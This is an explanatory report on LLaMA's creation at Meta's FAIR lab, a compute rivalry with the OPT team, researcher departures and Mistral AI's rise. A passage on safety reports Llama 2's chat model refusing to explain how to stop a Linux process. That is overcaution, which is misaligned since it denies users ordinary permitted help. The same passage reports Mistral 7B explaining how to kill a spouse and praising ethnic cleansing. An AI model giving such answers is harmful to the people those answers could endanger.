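# Meta's FAIR lab, the departures of 2023 to 2025 and the founding of Mistral AI

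## FAIR and how the first LLaMA model was built

In February 2023, a small team in the Paris office of FAIR, Meta's research lab, presented LLaMA, a family of language models that rivalled much larger ones. Two of its fourteen authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left the same year to co-found Mistral AI. By May 2025, only three of the fourteen still worked at Meta, according to Business Insider. The first departures stemmed from a dispute within FAIR over computer chips.

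### A research lab on academic terms

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the lab in December 2013, with teams in New York, London and Menlo Park, California, according to *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013). The lab was first called Facebook AI Research and later Fundamental AI Research. The company hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of neural networks, to run it. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal values.

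LeCun had resisted at first. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, he recalled telling Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, "I'm not leaving NYU and I'm not leaving New York." Facebook accepted both conditions. LeCun kept his professorship part-time and set up the New York team just up the street from the university. He said Zuckerberg wanted an advanced research lab with very ambitious goals. LeCun's own goals were to build intelligent machines and to understand human intelligence, and he thought machines as intelligent as people were far away. Because such goals can't be pursued on a product schedule, FAIR wasn't run on one. *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, McKay's article for the news site Maginative, describes the lab's founding mission as open-ended research, with projects as different as MRI scanning and language.

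One of LeCun's reasons for a New York office was that many European researchers would move there but not to California. In 2015 he also persuaded the company to open an office in Paris, according to Fortune (2025). The Paris office also trained its own researchers. Thomas Scialom, a Meta researcher who led the work on Llama 2, said in Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4* that Hugo Touvron and Lample, the LLaMA paper's first and last authors, both did their doctorates inside Meta through a French scheme that splits a PhD between a company and a university.

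### A smaller model and more text

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. These numbers are also called weights, and a model has "open weights" if its developer releases them so that others can run and modify it. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model. It is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour.

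Until 2022, most developers used their compute mainly to train larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, then showed with its Chinchilla model that for a fixed training budget, a smaller model trained on more text performs better. It recommended training a model of 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) accepted that result but objected that the Chinchilla recipe gives the best model for a given training budget and leaves out the cost of running it. A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model for every word it produces, and the running cost grows with the number of parameters. If many people are going to use a model, it is cheaper overall to choose a small one and train it long past the recipe's stopping point. The team found that its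 smallest model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model was trained on one trillion tokens, or about 150 tokens per parameter, more than seven times DeepMind's ratio. Training compute grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so at DeepMind's ratio the same compute would have trained a model of about 18 billion parameters on some 370 billion tokens. That model would probably have scored higher, but it would also have cost about 2.7 times as much to run. Scialom called following DeepMind's ratio the "Chinchilla trap". He said the LLaMA team could have had better numbers in its paper but preferred to make the model that other people would find most useful.

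This holds much more for the small models than for the large ones, as the figures for the whole family show. The last row is OPT-175B, the rival model from the same lab.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | GPU-hours, final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 1,000 | 149 | 82,432 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 | 1,000 | 77 | 135,168 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 | 1,400 | 43 | 530,432 |
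| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 | 1,400 | 21 | 1,022,362 |
| OPT-175B | 175 | about 300 | 1.7 | 809,472 |

LLaMA-65B almost exactly matched DeepMind's ratio of training tokens to parameters, so it was in effect a Chinchilla that outsiders could obtain. The smaller LLaMA models departed from that ratio by training on more tokens per parameter.

The team used only publicly available text so that it could release the model. According to a blogger's notes on a later talk by Lample (rootavish, 2023, *Notes on "Mistral 7B's secrets" talk by Lample*), Wikipedia in twenty languages came to 27 billion tokens, and the team needed about fifty times that. Web crawls made up 82% of the training data. The researchers removed duplicates and low-quality pages, and for the largest part of the crawl they trained a classifier to keep pages resembling those that Wikipedia cites.

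The comparison between LLaMA-13B and GPT-3, a model thirteen times its size, drew attention. On seven tests of common-sense reasoning with scores for both models, LLaMA-13B scored higher on five. Some margins were wide (78.1 against 60.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions) and others were negligible (79.2 against 78.9 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest ending to a passage). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, LLaMA-13B scored 46.9 and GPT-3 scored 43.9. The abstract's claim that LLaMA-13B "outperforms GPT-3 on most benchmarks" is therefore accurate, though on several tests the two models scored about the same. LLaMA-13B also ran on a single graphics chip, which made the practical difference between the models larger than the difference in their scores.

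LLaMA-65B beat Chinchilla on nearly all the common-sense tests but trailed it on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, by 63.4% to 67.5%. Touvron and colleagues suspected this was because their training data included only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while some competitors had used up to two terabytes of books.

### The dispute over compute

Besides the Paris group, a mostly US-based team at FAIR was also building language models, and had released OPT-175B in May 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the model as an attempt to reproduce GPT-3 at its original size and share it with researchers. It roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of the sixteen or so tasks the team tried. But the design was already becoming outdated. *OPT* cites the Chinchilla result and concedes that models of this kind may have had too little training data for their size.

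The main source for what happened next between the two teams is an article that Kalley Huang and Sylvia Varnham O'Regan published in The Information on 5 September 2023. Its opening paragraphs, reproduced in Slashdot's *Inside Meta's AI Drama* (2023), attribute the story to unnamed "people with direct knowledge of the matter". They describe researchers who quit "embittered" by a battle over computing resources with a team whose model Meta later abandoned.

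According to McKay's summary of the article, the Paris team began work on a smaller model, believing that efficiency could let it match larger ones, and felt it was getting less compute than the OPT team. McKay writes that the disagreements went up the chain of command and that management's decisions did not settle them. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, told The Information that a group of leaders from different parts of the business divided computing resources roughly once a month, and she admitted to "some tension" between the Llama team and others over the results.

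Pineau's statement, the only one on the record, is mild, but it confirms that the teams competed for chips. The procedure she describes would have made the competition worse. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing LLaMA took about five months. If decisions were already made monthly in 2022, a project of that length came up for decision about five times, each time before people who needed chips for their own products.

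Meta as a company was also short of chips. According to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2023), it was several steps behind Google by 2022. Google had been using its own AI chips since 2015, while Meta still had to refit its data centres for graphics chips, which use more power, produce more heat and must be placed close together.

The published figures allow a partial check of whether the Paris team got less than its fair share of computing power. Training LLaMA-65B, the largest version, occupied 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for about 21 days, or 1.03 million GPU-hours (the paper's own table gives 1,022,362). The same table gives 809,472 for OPT-175B, assuming that 992 A100s ran for 34 days. On these figures, LLaMA-65B took about a quarter more compute than OPT-175B, despite being a much smaller model.

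The 34-day figure assumes that training ran at top speed without interruption. Lockwood, who has collected the technical details of the run, dates it from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 and cites Susan Zhang, OPT's first author, for a training time of 56 days. Dividing his figure for the total computation by the top speed that the OPT team reported gives almost exactly 34 days. In practice, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and took more than a hundred machines out of service. Counted over 56 days, the run occupied the GPUs for about 1.3 million GPU-hours. The LLaMA figure is also calculated from the team's processing speed with no allowance for stoppages, so the two figures in the table are comparable.

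Final runs are also the smaller part of the total computing. In Buteau's digest of his interviews, Lample stresses the months of experiments on data, model settings and stable training code that came before the final run. The four final LLaMA runs took 1.8 million GPU-hours. For the whole project, five months on 2,048 chips would be about 7.5 million GPU-hours, and the paper's estimate of the electricity used implies about 6 million. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OPT-175B, including trial runs and downtime, took only about twice the resources of its final run.

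By the time it was building LLaMA in earnest, the Paris team had 2,048 chips, probably more than OPT-175B ever used. This doesn't refute the complaint, but the two flagship runs never competed for the same machines, because the OPT-175B run was over by early January 2022, before DeepMind had published the result on which LLaMA's design rests. The grievance more likely concerned the months in between, when the Paris researchers had an idea and the OPT team had a finished model, a name and follow-up projects such as OPT-IML, a version trained to follow instructions. It may also have concerned how long the Paris team had to argue before it got its chips. No public figures show how FAIR divided its chips month by month in 2022, so the charge of unfairness rests on The Information's sources.

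The two camps also helped each other. Naman Goyal, one of OPT's three lead authors, also co-wrote the LLaMA paper. The LLaMA paper thanks the other two, Zhang and Stephen Roller, for help with removing duplicate data. The OPT paper thanks Antoine Bordes, the head of FAIR's Paris site, and Armand Joulin, a LLaMA author, for supporting the project inside the company. Help with data is real work, even if acknowledgements are often partly a courtesy. The rivalry seems to have been more about machines and recognition than about any refusal to cooperate.

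### Release, a resignation and the end of OPT

By the start of 2023 the Paris model, under the working name Genesis, was nearly ready. The researchers asked to release it openly, which led to a second argument, this time with Meta's legal and policy teams. According to The New York Times (2023), those teams feared that people would misuse the model and that Meta, after years of criticism over hate speech and misinformation, would take the blame. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Zuckerberg that an open approach could attract regulators. LeCun supported open release and had long argued that outside developers would improve Meta's technology faster than Meta could alone. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 strengthened his case. Meta had recently released its own model for scientists, Galactica, but withdrew it after three days.

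Zuckerberg decided in late January to move fast, and Meta announced the model, now called LLaMA, on 24 February. As a compromise, Meta gave the model to about 4,000 outside researchers, and it soon had more than 100,000 requests for access. Within days someone posted the model on 4chan, and Meta lost control over who had it. Two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg in June to demand an explanation. In an interview at the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026, available on Dailymotion, LeCun said that the first Llama "was not really open" and described weekly debates among Meta's leadership before the company agreed to open its successor.

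Bordes had resigned about a week before the announcement. McKay writes that he was overworked and burnt out from keeping California hours in Paris, and that his departure deepened the split between the French and American researchers, with people beginning to leave from both sides. The timing fits, but the causal claim comes from the same unnamed sources as the rest of the account, and the departures may have had other causes. Meta had begun company-wide layoffs in November, and in February it set up GenAI, a product organisation that drew researchers out of FAIR.

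Credit was also a sore point. Meta received praise for LLaMA, but for some of the people who had built it, the praise was "too little, too late", according to Slashdot's extract. LeCun, the lab's best-known figure, disclaimed any credit on 27 November 2025, writing on X that he had worked on none of the Llama models and that the first came from about a dozen people at FAIR in Paris, Blockchain News reported.

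Meta then dropped OPT, and it is hard to see what else it could have done given the test scores. On MMLU, where guessing among the four answers gives 25%, OPT-30B scored 26.1% and LLaMA-33B scored 57.8%. The company put members of both teams to work on Llama 2. The author list of *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) includes six of the fourteen LLaMA authors and four of the nineteen from OPT, with Goyal again in both groups. Lample and Lacroix are not on it.

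## How LLaMA researchers founded Mistral AI

By the time Llama 2 came out in July 2023, Lample and Lacroix had left Meta and were running Mistral AI in Paris with Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher.

### Three founders and their reasons

The founders' pitch to investors, *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo*, presents Lample as the leader of the LLaMA project and Lacroix as its technical lead. Mensch never worked on LLaMA, though some reports imply that he did. At DeepMind he was a lead author of the Chinchilla study, which the LLaMA team took as its starting point. He also worked on Retro, a language model that looks up passages in a large database, and on Flamingo, which handles images as well as text.

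The three met as students, according to *Building With Mistral* (2023), a post by Lightspeed, the venture capital firm that led their first funding round. Mensch and Lample were in the same year at École Polytechnique, an elite engineering school near Paris, and Lacroix studied at the École Normale Supérieure. In an interview for McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, Mensch said they had known each other for ten years. He also said that all three had been living in Silicon Valley, but this is hard to reconcile with other accounts. The LLaMA team worked in Paris, and according to Fortune, Mensch worked at DeepMind's Paris lab.

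In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch told Gil that he and his co-founders had always had the idea of starting a company. They were "waiting for the hour, and the hour came with GPT". He said they could hire a good team from the first day and, because others had gone before them, move quickly. He gave McKinsey much the same reason. Speaking to TIME about the people who joined later, he said that many scientists missed the days when researchers shared their results freely. Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* likewise describes a technology industry that was closing off in 2022.

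None of this mentions a fight over chips. The closest thing to a complaint about an employer is the memo's description of the first five recruits as keen to leave companies that "undergo constant reorganisations". The phrase would fit Meta, which had just set up GenAI, but the memo names no company.

The press gave other motives. The Information's unnamed sources blamed the battle over compute. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products*, reported the departures alongside Meta's shift towards products. In *Mistral AI*, a profile for investors, Burton and Maini (2025) write that the founders began talking in 2021 because they were frustrated by the industry's move to proprietary models. If that date is right, the idea is older than both ChatGPT and the rivalry between LLaMA and OPT.

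These accounts can all be true. The three friends may have had a plan for years, ChatGPT may have made investors willing to fund it, and a quarrel at work may have made it easier to leave. But the explanations on record come from Mensch, who was not at Meta and, as chief executive, had little reason to make his colleagues' grievances public.

Mistral AI was probably founded in April 2023, although published dates range from February to May. The company gives April, as do Rojas (2025), in *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes*, and most later reports, usually with 28 April as the day. The May date comes from the Financial Times, which wrote in mid-June that the company was four weeks old and may have been counting from the start of operations. École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023) gives February, but the same article, dated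 10 December, also says the company launched eight months earlier, which would be April.

### €105 million without a product

Mistral's first employee started on 5 June 2023. Eight days later the company announced a €105 million seed round (a start-up's first institutional funding), the largest Europe had seen. The round valued Mistral at €240 million including the new money, according to The Irish Times' *Four-week-old AI start-up raises record €105m in European push*, a reprint of the Financial Times report. If the investors received only new shares, they got about 44% of the company and valued it at €135 million before their investment.

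Lightspeed led the round. The other investors included former Google head Eric Schmidt, French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel and the French state investment bank Bpifrance. Taylor (2023) reported in *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded* that the advertising group JCDecaux also took part.

In the seven-page memo, the founders promised that by the end of 2023 Mistral would train models that beat ChatGPT 3.5 "by a large margin" and release some of them under a permissive licence. Within four years, they said, it would offer the best technology in the field. Mistral planned to rent 1,536 of Nvidia's H100 chips from September and to license high-quality text from publishers. The founders also claimed that their experience would let them train models 10 to 100 times more efficiently than public methods allowed, though investors had no obvious way to check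 this.

Investors backed Mistral mainly for its people. In its pitch memo, the company argued that the few researchers who had built such systems were now "the limiting factor" for anyone entering the market. Smith and Lewin (2023) reported in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* that one investor gave this as a key reason for backing the team. Antoine Moyroud of Lightspeed estimated that 80 to 100 people in the world had comparable experience. Mensch later told TIME that Mistral had attracted about 15 people who knew how to train these models, perhaps 10% of the total, which implies a pool of about 150. Both men had an interest in making the pool look small, but their guesses are fairly close.

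The founders also offered political connections and a European alternative to OpenAI. The memo lists three more founding team members: Jean-Charles Samuelian and Charles Gorintin, who ran the French health-tech company Alan, and Cédric O, a former digital minister under President Macron. The memo calls the lack of a serious European contender "a major geopolitical issue".

"At first, we hired our friends," Mensch told TIME. A job advertisement in mid-June gave the team's size as 12 people. Two early recruits, Marie-Anne Lachaux and Thibaut Lavril, had co-written the LLaMA paper and then worked on Llama 2. By October, 18 people had signed Mistral's first research paper, including four who had co-written the LLaMA paper: Lachaux, Lavril and two of Mistral's founders.

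Florian Bressand, Mistral's chief business officer, told CNBC in early 2024 that more than half of the team behind Llama now worked for Mistral. The paper's author list doesn't support his claim. Four of LLaMA's fourteen authors went to Mistral, and the later count in Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus* is five, still less than half.

### Mistral 7B

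Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023. The paper *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) describes it as a transformer, the standard type of network for language models, with "a few changes" from Llama. The model has the same number of layers (32) and the same internal width as LLaMA-7B. The main changes are to attention, the step in which the model uses information from earlier text.

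A transformer stores a "key" and a "value" for each earlier token. To process a new token, it compares that token with the stored keys and draws most on the values whose keys match best. In both LLaMA-7B and Mistral 7B, each layer does this 32 times in parallel, in units called heads. Every head in LLaMA-7B has its own keys and values. Mistral 7B uses grouped-query attention, with four heads sharing each set, so it stores 8 sets per layer instead of 32 and needs a quarter of the memory for them.

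Sliding-window attention limits each layer to the last 4,096 tokens. Older text still has an indirect influence, because the tokens inside the window already carry information from earlier ones. Over 32 layers the theoretical reach is about 131,000 tokens, although Buteau, in his notes on an interview with Lample, cautions that this doesn't guarantee reliable recall of distant text. The model can overwrite keys and values that fall outside the window, which cuts the memory they need by a factor of eight on a text of 32,000 tokens. Both methods together reduce it to about one thirty-second of what LLaMA's design would need.

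In Mistral's tests the model beat Llama 2 13B, which has almost twice as many parameters. The margin depended heavily on the subject:

| Test | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 52.2% | 34.3% |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 47.5% | 35.4% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 69.9% | 69.6% |

Jiang and colleagues state that their model beats Llama on every benchmark, but they also describe the two as level on knowledge, probably because a smaller model can store fewer facts. They ran all the tests on both models themselves. Outside evidence comes from a public website where visitors compared anonymous answers from the chat versions. They preferred Mistral's 5,020 times and Llama's 4,143 times, or about 55% to 45%. That is a clear lead, though smaller than the one in mathematics.

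The attention methods mostly make the model more efficient to run. Jiang and colleagues credit both to earlier papers, and Meta had used grouped-query attention in the largest Llama 2 model. The better scores therefore probably came from the training data and the length of training. Jiang and colleagues disclose neither, although both were disclosed in the LLaMA paper. In its memo, Mistral had criticized competitors for keeping their data secret, but a year later Mensch told TIME that much of the company's intellectual property lay in how it selected and treated data, and that "we are defensive about our IP".

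Mistral's speed is the best evidence that know-how had moved with the founders. Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) reports that the work took three months, including rebuilding the company's training software and data pipeline from scratch. Mensch usually says four months. He told Gil that the team started with no GPUs and trained the model on about 500. Even if all 500 had run for four months, they would have used less than 1.5 million GPU-hours, at most about a quarter of the estimate for the whole LLaMA project. That project, though, produced four models, some of them much larger.

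Some of what the LLaMA veterans knew, such as which problems to check for, came from experience and is hard to learn from papers. Buteau reports Lample's story of a numerical precision setting that looked safe in small tests but made a large Llama run go wrong after about two weeks.

Still, Mistral 7B can't show how much of the result was due to the former LLaMA researchers. Fourteen of the paper's eighteen authors had not co-written the LLaMA paper, and Mensch brought his own experience from DeepMind. LLaMA's design was public, so any well-funded team could have started from it. There was no comparable team without LLaMA veterans to measure Mistral against. A good small model also doesn't prove that the same group could build one of the largest.

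### From seed round to €21 billion

In the memo, Mistral had planned to raise a second round of 200 million in the third quarter of 2024. It raised nearly twice that in December 2023, and its valuation kept rising.

| Round | Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | June 2023 | €105 million | €240 million |
| Series A | December 2023 | €385 million | about €2 billion |
| Series B | June 2024 | €600 million | almost €6 billion |
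| Series C | September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion |
| Series D | September 2026 | €3 billion | more than €21 billion |

The five rounds total about €5.8 billion. Industrial companies have largely replaced venture capitalists as lead investors. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion in 2025 and became the largest shareholder, according to Sacra. Samsung Electronics led the 2026 round, which nearly doubled the valuation (Euronews, *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round*, 2026). The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026).

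When Mistral AI announced its 2026 round in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, it gave no sales figure but said it served more than 125 large companies, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. In May 2024 Mensch told TIME that Mistral was not profitable and had spent a little over €25 million in twelve months.

The valuation reflects demand for a European supplier more than a lead in technology. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner* judged that competitors had clearly outpaced Mistral in developing models, especially since Anthropic released Claude Mythos. In October 2026, Mensch said that Mistral would catch up with the American companies within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). The memo's deadline for offering the best technology is in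 2027.

### Open weights and safety

Mistral released Mistral 7B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use and modify the model, including commercially. It released Mixtral 8x7B on the same terms in December 2023 and said that the model matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard tests. That result roughly kept the memo's promise for that year, though not "by a large margin". But the company sold access to its next, stronger models, Mistral Medium and Mistral Large, and kept their weights closed.

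Critics saw a change of course, but Mensch told TIME there had been none. The memo supports him, since it says that Mistral would keep "the strongest and most specialised models reserved for negotiated access". For two years the company mostly followed that plan. Burton and Maini found in September 2025 that most of its freely licensed models were the smaller ones. Mistral then opened its largest models too. It released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, and on 29 October 2026 it released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, under the company's own licence. Some specialised models, such as Codestral 25.08 for programming, remain closed.

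The memo promised staged releases and early access for a "red team", people who try to provoke harmful behaviour so that the developer can correct it. Mistral instead released Mistral 7B by posting a link on Twitter that let users download the model from one another's computers, so nobody could withdraw it. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* reported that the safety researcher Paul Röttger and the site's own journalists had found that the model would explain how to kill one's wife and discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing. Röttger's main objection was that Mistral hadn't mentioned safety at all, while Meta had made it a key design principle of Llama 2. Mistral added a note to its release post, *Mistral 7B* (2023), that the chat version had no "moderation mechanism", but only after Röttger published his examples.

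In the research paper two weeks later, Jiang and colleagues proposed a remedy, a short standing instruction to be careful and avoid harmful content. With it, the chat version refused all 175 unsafe requests in Mistral's test, but anyone running the model can leave the instruction out. The researchers also pointed to a drawback of Meta's caution. When asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, Llama 2's chat model refused on ethical grounds, while Mistral's gave the command.

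Mistral has since kept to the view that safeguards belong in the application around a model. In November 2024 it launched a filter that sorts text into nine categories. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) argues for protection at "system level". That works for customers who use the filter, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Mensch denies that this is a problem. He compared models to the C programming language, which nobody bans even though people can write malware in it.

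Mistral and Meta both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. When TIME asked Mensch that same month whether he could imagine holding a model back because of its capabilities, he said, "Not in the foreseeable future."

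In July 2025, Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Cédric O had once warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral, but by 2024 Mensch considered it workable, because the company already documented and evaluated its models as the law required. His remaining worry was how much Mistral would have to disclose about its training data.

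## Who left FAIR from 2023 to 2025, and where they went

By May 2025, eleven of the fourteen LLaMA authors had left Meta. Five worked at Mistral and the other six at six different organisations. The table is based on Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent*, which used the researchers' LinkedIn profiles.

| Author | Left Meta | Time at Meta | Employer in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
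| Guillaume Lample | early 2023 | 7 years | Mistral AI |
| Edouard Grave | February 2023 | 7 years 2 months | Kyutai |
| Gautier Izacard | March 2023 | 3 years 2 months | Microsoft AI |
| Armand Joulin | May 2023 | 8 years 8 months | Google DeepMind |
| Timothée Lacroix | June 2023 | 8 years 5 months | Mistral AI |
| Marie-Anne Lachaux | June 2023 | 5 years | Mistral AI |
| Thibaut Lavril | June 2023 | 4 years 5 months | Mistral AI |
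| Eric Hambro | November 2023 | 3 years 3 months | Anthropic |
| Aurélien Rodriguez | July 2024 | 2 years 7 months | Cohere |
| Baptiste Rozière | August 2024 | 5 years 1 month | Mistral AI |
| Naman Goyal | February 2025 | 6 years 7 months | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet, Faisal Azhar | still there | | Meta |

Kyutai is a non-profit research lab in Paris, and Cohere sells language models to businesses. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in late 2024.

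Seven of the eleven left in the first half of 2023, including four of the five who went to Mistral. The remaining four left one at a time over the next twenty months.

Anyone who moved from FAIR to GenAI, Meta's product organisation, left FAIR but stayed at Meta. GenAI took over Llama, and the Llama 2 paper appeared under its name. Touvron, the first author of the Llama and Llama 2 papers, probably moved to GenAI, which would mean that FAIR kept fewer than three of the fourteen. Goyal also worked on Llama 2, so he may have done the same before leaving Meta.

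Nobody seems to have repeated the count since. Johnivan (2025), in *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*, gives the same figures but takes them from Business Insider. There is no reliable later report of Touvron, Martinet or Azhar leaving Meta. But the count was made before the October 2025 layoffs, so it can't show whether they are still there.

### Why the press counts differ

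According to The Decoder, The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-2023 that six of the fourteen had left or announced that they would. That September, The Information's unnamed sources put the figure at "more than half". Based on Business Insider's dates, seven had left by then, exactly half. Hambro, the eighth, left in November. The Information's sources may have already known he was leaving, or they may have rounded up.

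In a November 2025 Fortune profile of LeCun, Smith (2025) repeated the claim that more than half the authors had left "within months" of the paper's publication. That is true only if nine months counts as "within months," and Business Insider dates the earliest departure to January 2023, before the paper came out.

Departures can also take time to appear on LinkedIn. On the day of The Information's article, a reader commenting on Slashdot checked the authors' profiles and found that only four had left, three for Mistral and one for the start-up Inflection AI. Business Insider, using the same website almost two years later, found that seven had left by that day, so some of them had evidently updated their profiles late. Business Insider's count could have missed a recent exit for the same reason.

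### Departures beyond the LLaMA team

Reports of a wider "brain drain" often combine departures from FAIR with those from other parts of Meta. The table lists some of the best-known people who left and the team each one worked in.

| Person | Team at Meta | Left Meta | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiming He | FAIR | early 2024 | MIT |
| Abhishek Das | FAIR | March 2024 | Yutori (co-founder) |
| Devi Parikh | GenAI | March 2024 | Yutori (co-founder) |
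| Erik Meijer | PyTorch organisation | March 2024 | own start-up |
| Chaya Nayak | GenAI, product management | August 2025 | OpenAI |
| Soumith Chintala | PyTorch | late 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Andrea Madotto | FAIR | late 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Piotr Dollár | FAIR | by April 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| James Sun | language-model training | by April 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab |

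Only four of the nine left FAIR itself, and only Kaiming He went to a university. The list probably understates how many people returned to academia, because reporters may pay more attention to those who found or join well-funded companies than to those who become professors.

*The 'Meta AI mafia' brain drain continues* (Goldman, 2024) reports the three exits of March 2024. Das was a research scientist at FAIR. Parikh led GenAI's research on image and video generation and on models that handle several kinds of data. Meijer worked in the organisation that runs PyTorch, Meta's free software for building neural networks, and had previously led a 50-person research group that Meta laid off in November 2022. Das and Parikh then founded Yutori with a third Meta researcher, Dhruv Batra. *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (Goldman, 2025) lists this move among Meta's losses. In June 2025,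 more than fourteen months after Parikh and Das had left, Fortune (2025) still named them as examples of talent that Meta had been losing "for the past year".

Meijer suggested to Goldman that the timing followed Meta's annual performance reviews. That could explain three departures in one month, but it doesn't fit the LLaMA authors well, since four of them left in May and June.

TechCrunch's *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain* names the four people who joined Thinking Machines. Dollár was a research director and co-wrote *Segment Anything*, a well-known paper on picking out objects in images. Madotto worked at FAIR on language models that also handle other kinds of data. Some researchers were laid off. Yuandong Tian, who led a FAIR group working on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), lost his job in the October 2025 layoffs, according to the training company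 AI CERTs.

Another group of departures, in August 2025, had little to do with FAIR. Two months earlier Meta had put all its AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), and hired researchers from rivals on very large pay packages. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* (Murphy, Criddle and Hammond, 2025) reported on 29 August that a handful of the new recruits were already leaving, along with more than half a dozen long-serving employees. One former insider told the reporters that some recruits were frustrated at having to compete for computing power they had been promised. The LLaMA team had made much the same complaint in 2022.

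Meta replied that "some attrition is normal for any organisation of this size" and that most of those leaving had been at the company for years. The second claim seems right, since Nayak had been there for nine years and Loredana Crisan, also from GenAI, for ten. Meta was talking about the people then leaving MSL, not the LLaMA authors. When Business Insider asked about the LLaMA authors three months earlier, a Meta spokesperson only pointed to a post on X.

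The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* reports that, according to Meta's spokesperson, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal never started at TBD Lab, the small group within MSL that trains Meta's largest models. Some early reports had wrongly said that they quit the lab.

### Returns to Meta

Rob Fergus, who helped found FAIR, came back in May 2025 to run it after about five years at Google DeepMind. He replaced Joelle Pineau, who had announced her departure the month before.

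Andrew Tulloch left Meta in 2023 and then co-founded Thinking Machines. Meta hired him back in October 2025 after failing to buy the start-up. The offer was reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta called that figure "ridiculous", according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. He stayed for eleven months. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported on 9 September 2026 that Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new Muse models. He had returned to TBD Lab, so his second departure was not a loss to FAIR.

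Meta and Thinking Machines have in effect exchanged staff. By April 2026 Meta had hired five of the start-up's founding members, according to The Next Web (2026), or seven by TechCrunch's count. One of them, Joshua Gross, had worked at Meta before. Thinking Machines has struggled more generally to keep its founders. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year.

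### How unusual the losses were

The LLaMA authors were a tiny part of a lab of about 1,000 people and were among those rivals most wanted to hire, so their departures are a poor guide to the rate for FAIR as a whole. It is fairer to compare LLaMA with other well-known AI papers.

| Paper | Published | Authors who had left | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta) | February 2023 | 8 of 14 (57%) | 13 months |
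| LLaMA (Meta) | February 2023 | 11 of 14 (79%) | 27 months |
| OPT (Meta) | May 2022 | 8 of 19 (42%) | about 13 months |
| AlphaFold2 (DeepMind) | July 2021 | 13 of 29 (45%) | about 5 years |
| Transformer (Google) | June 2017 | 8 of 8 (100%) | about 6 years |

The AlphaFold2 paper describes a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The figure comes from the British data company Zeki Data. Nolan (2026) describes the company's analysis in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, later returned to Google, then left again for OpenAI in June 2026.

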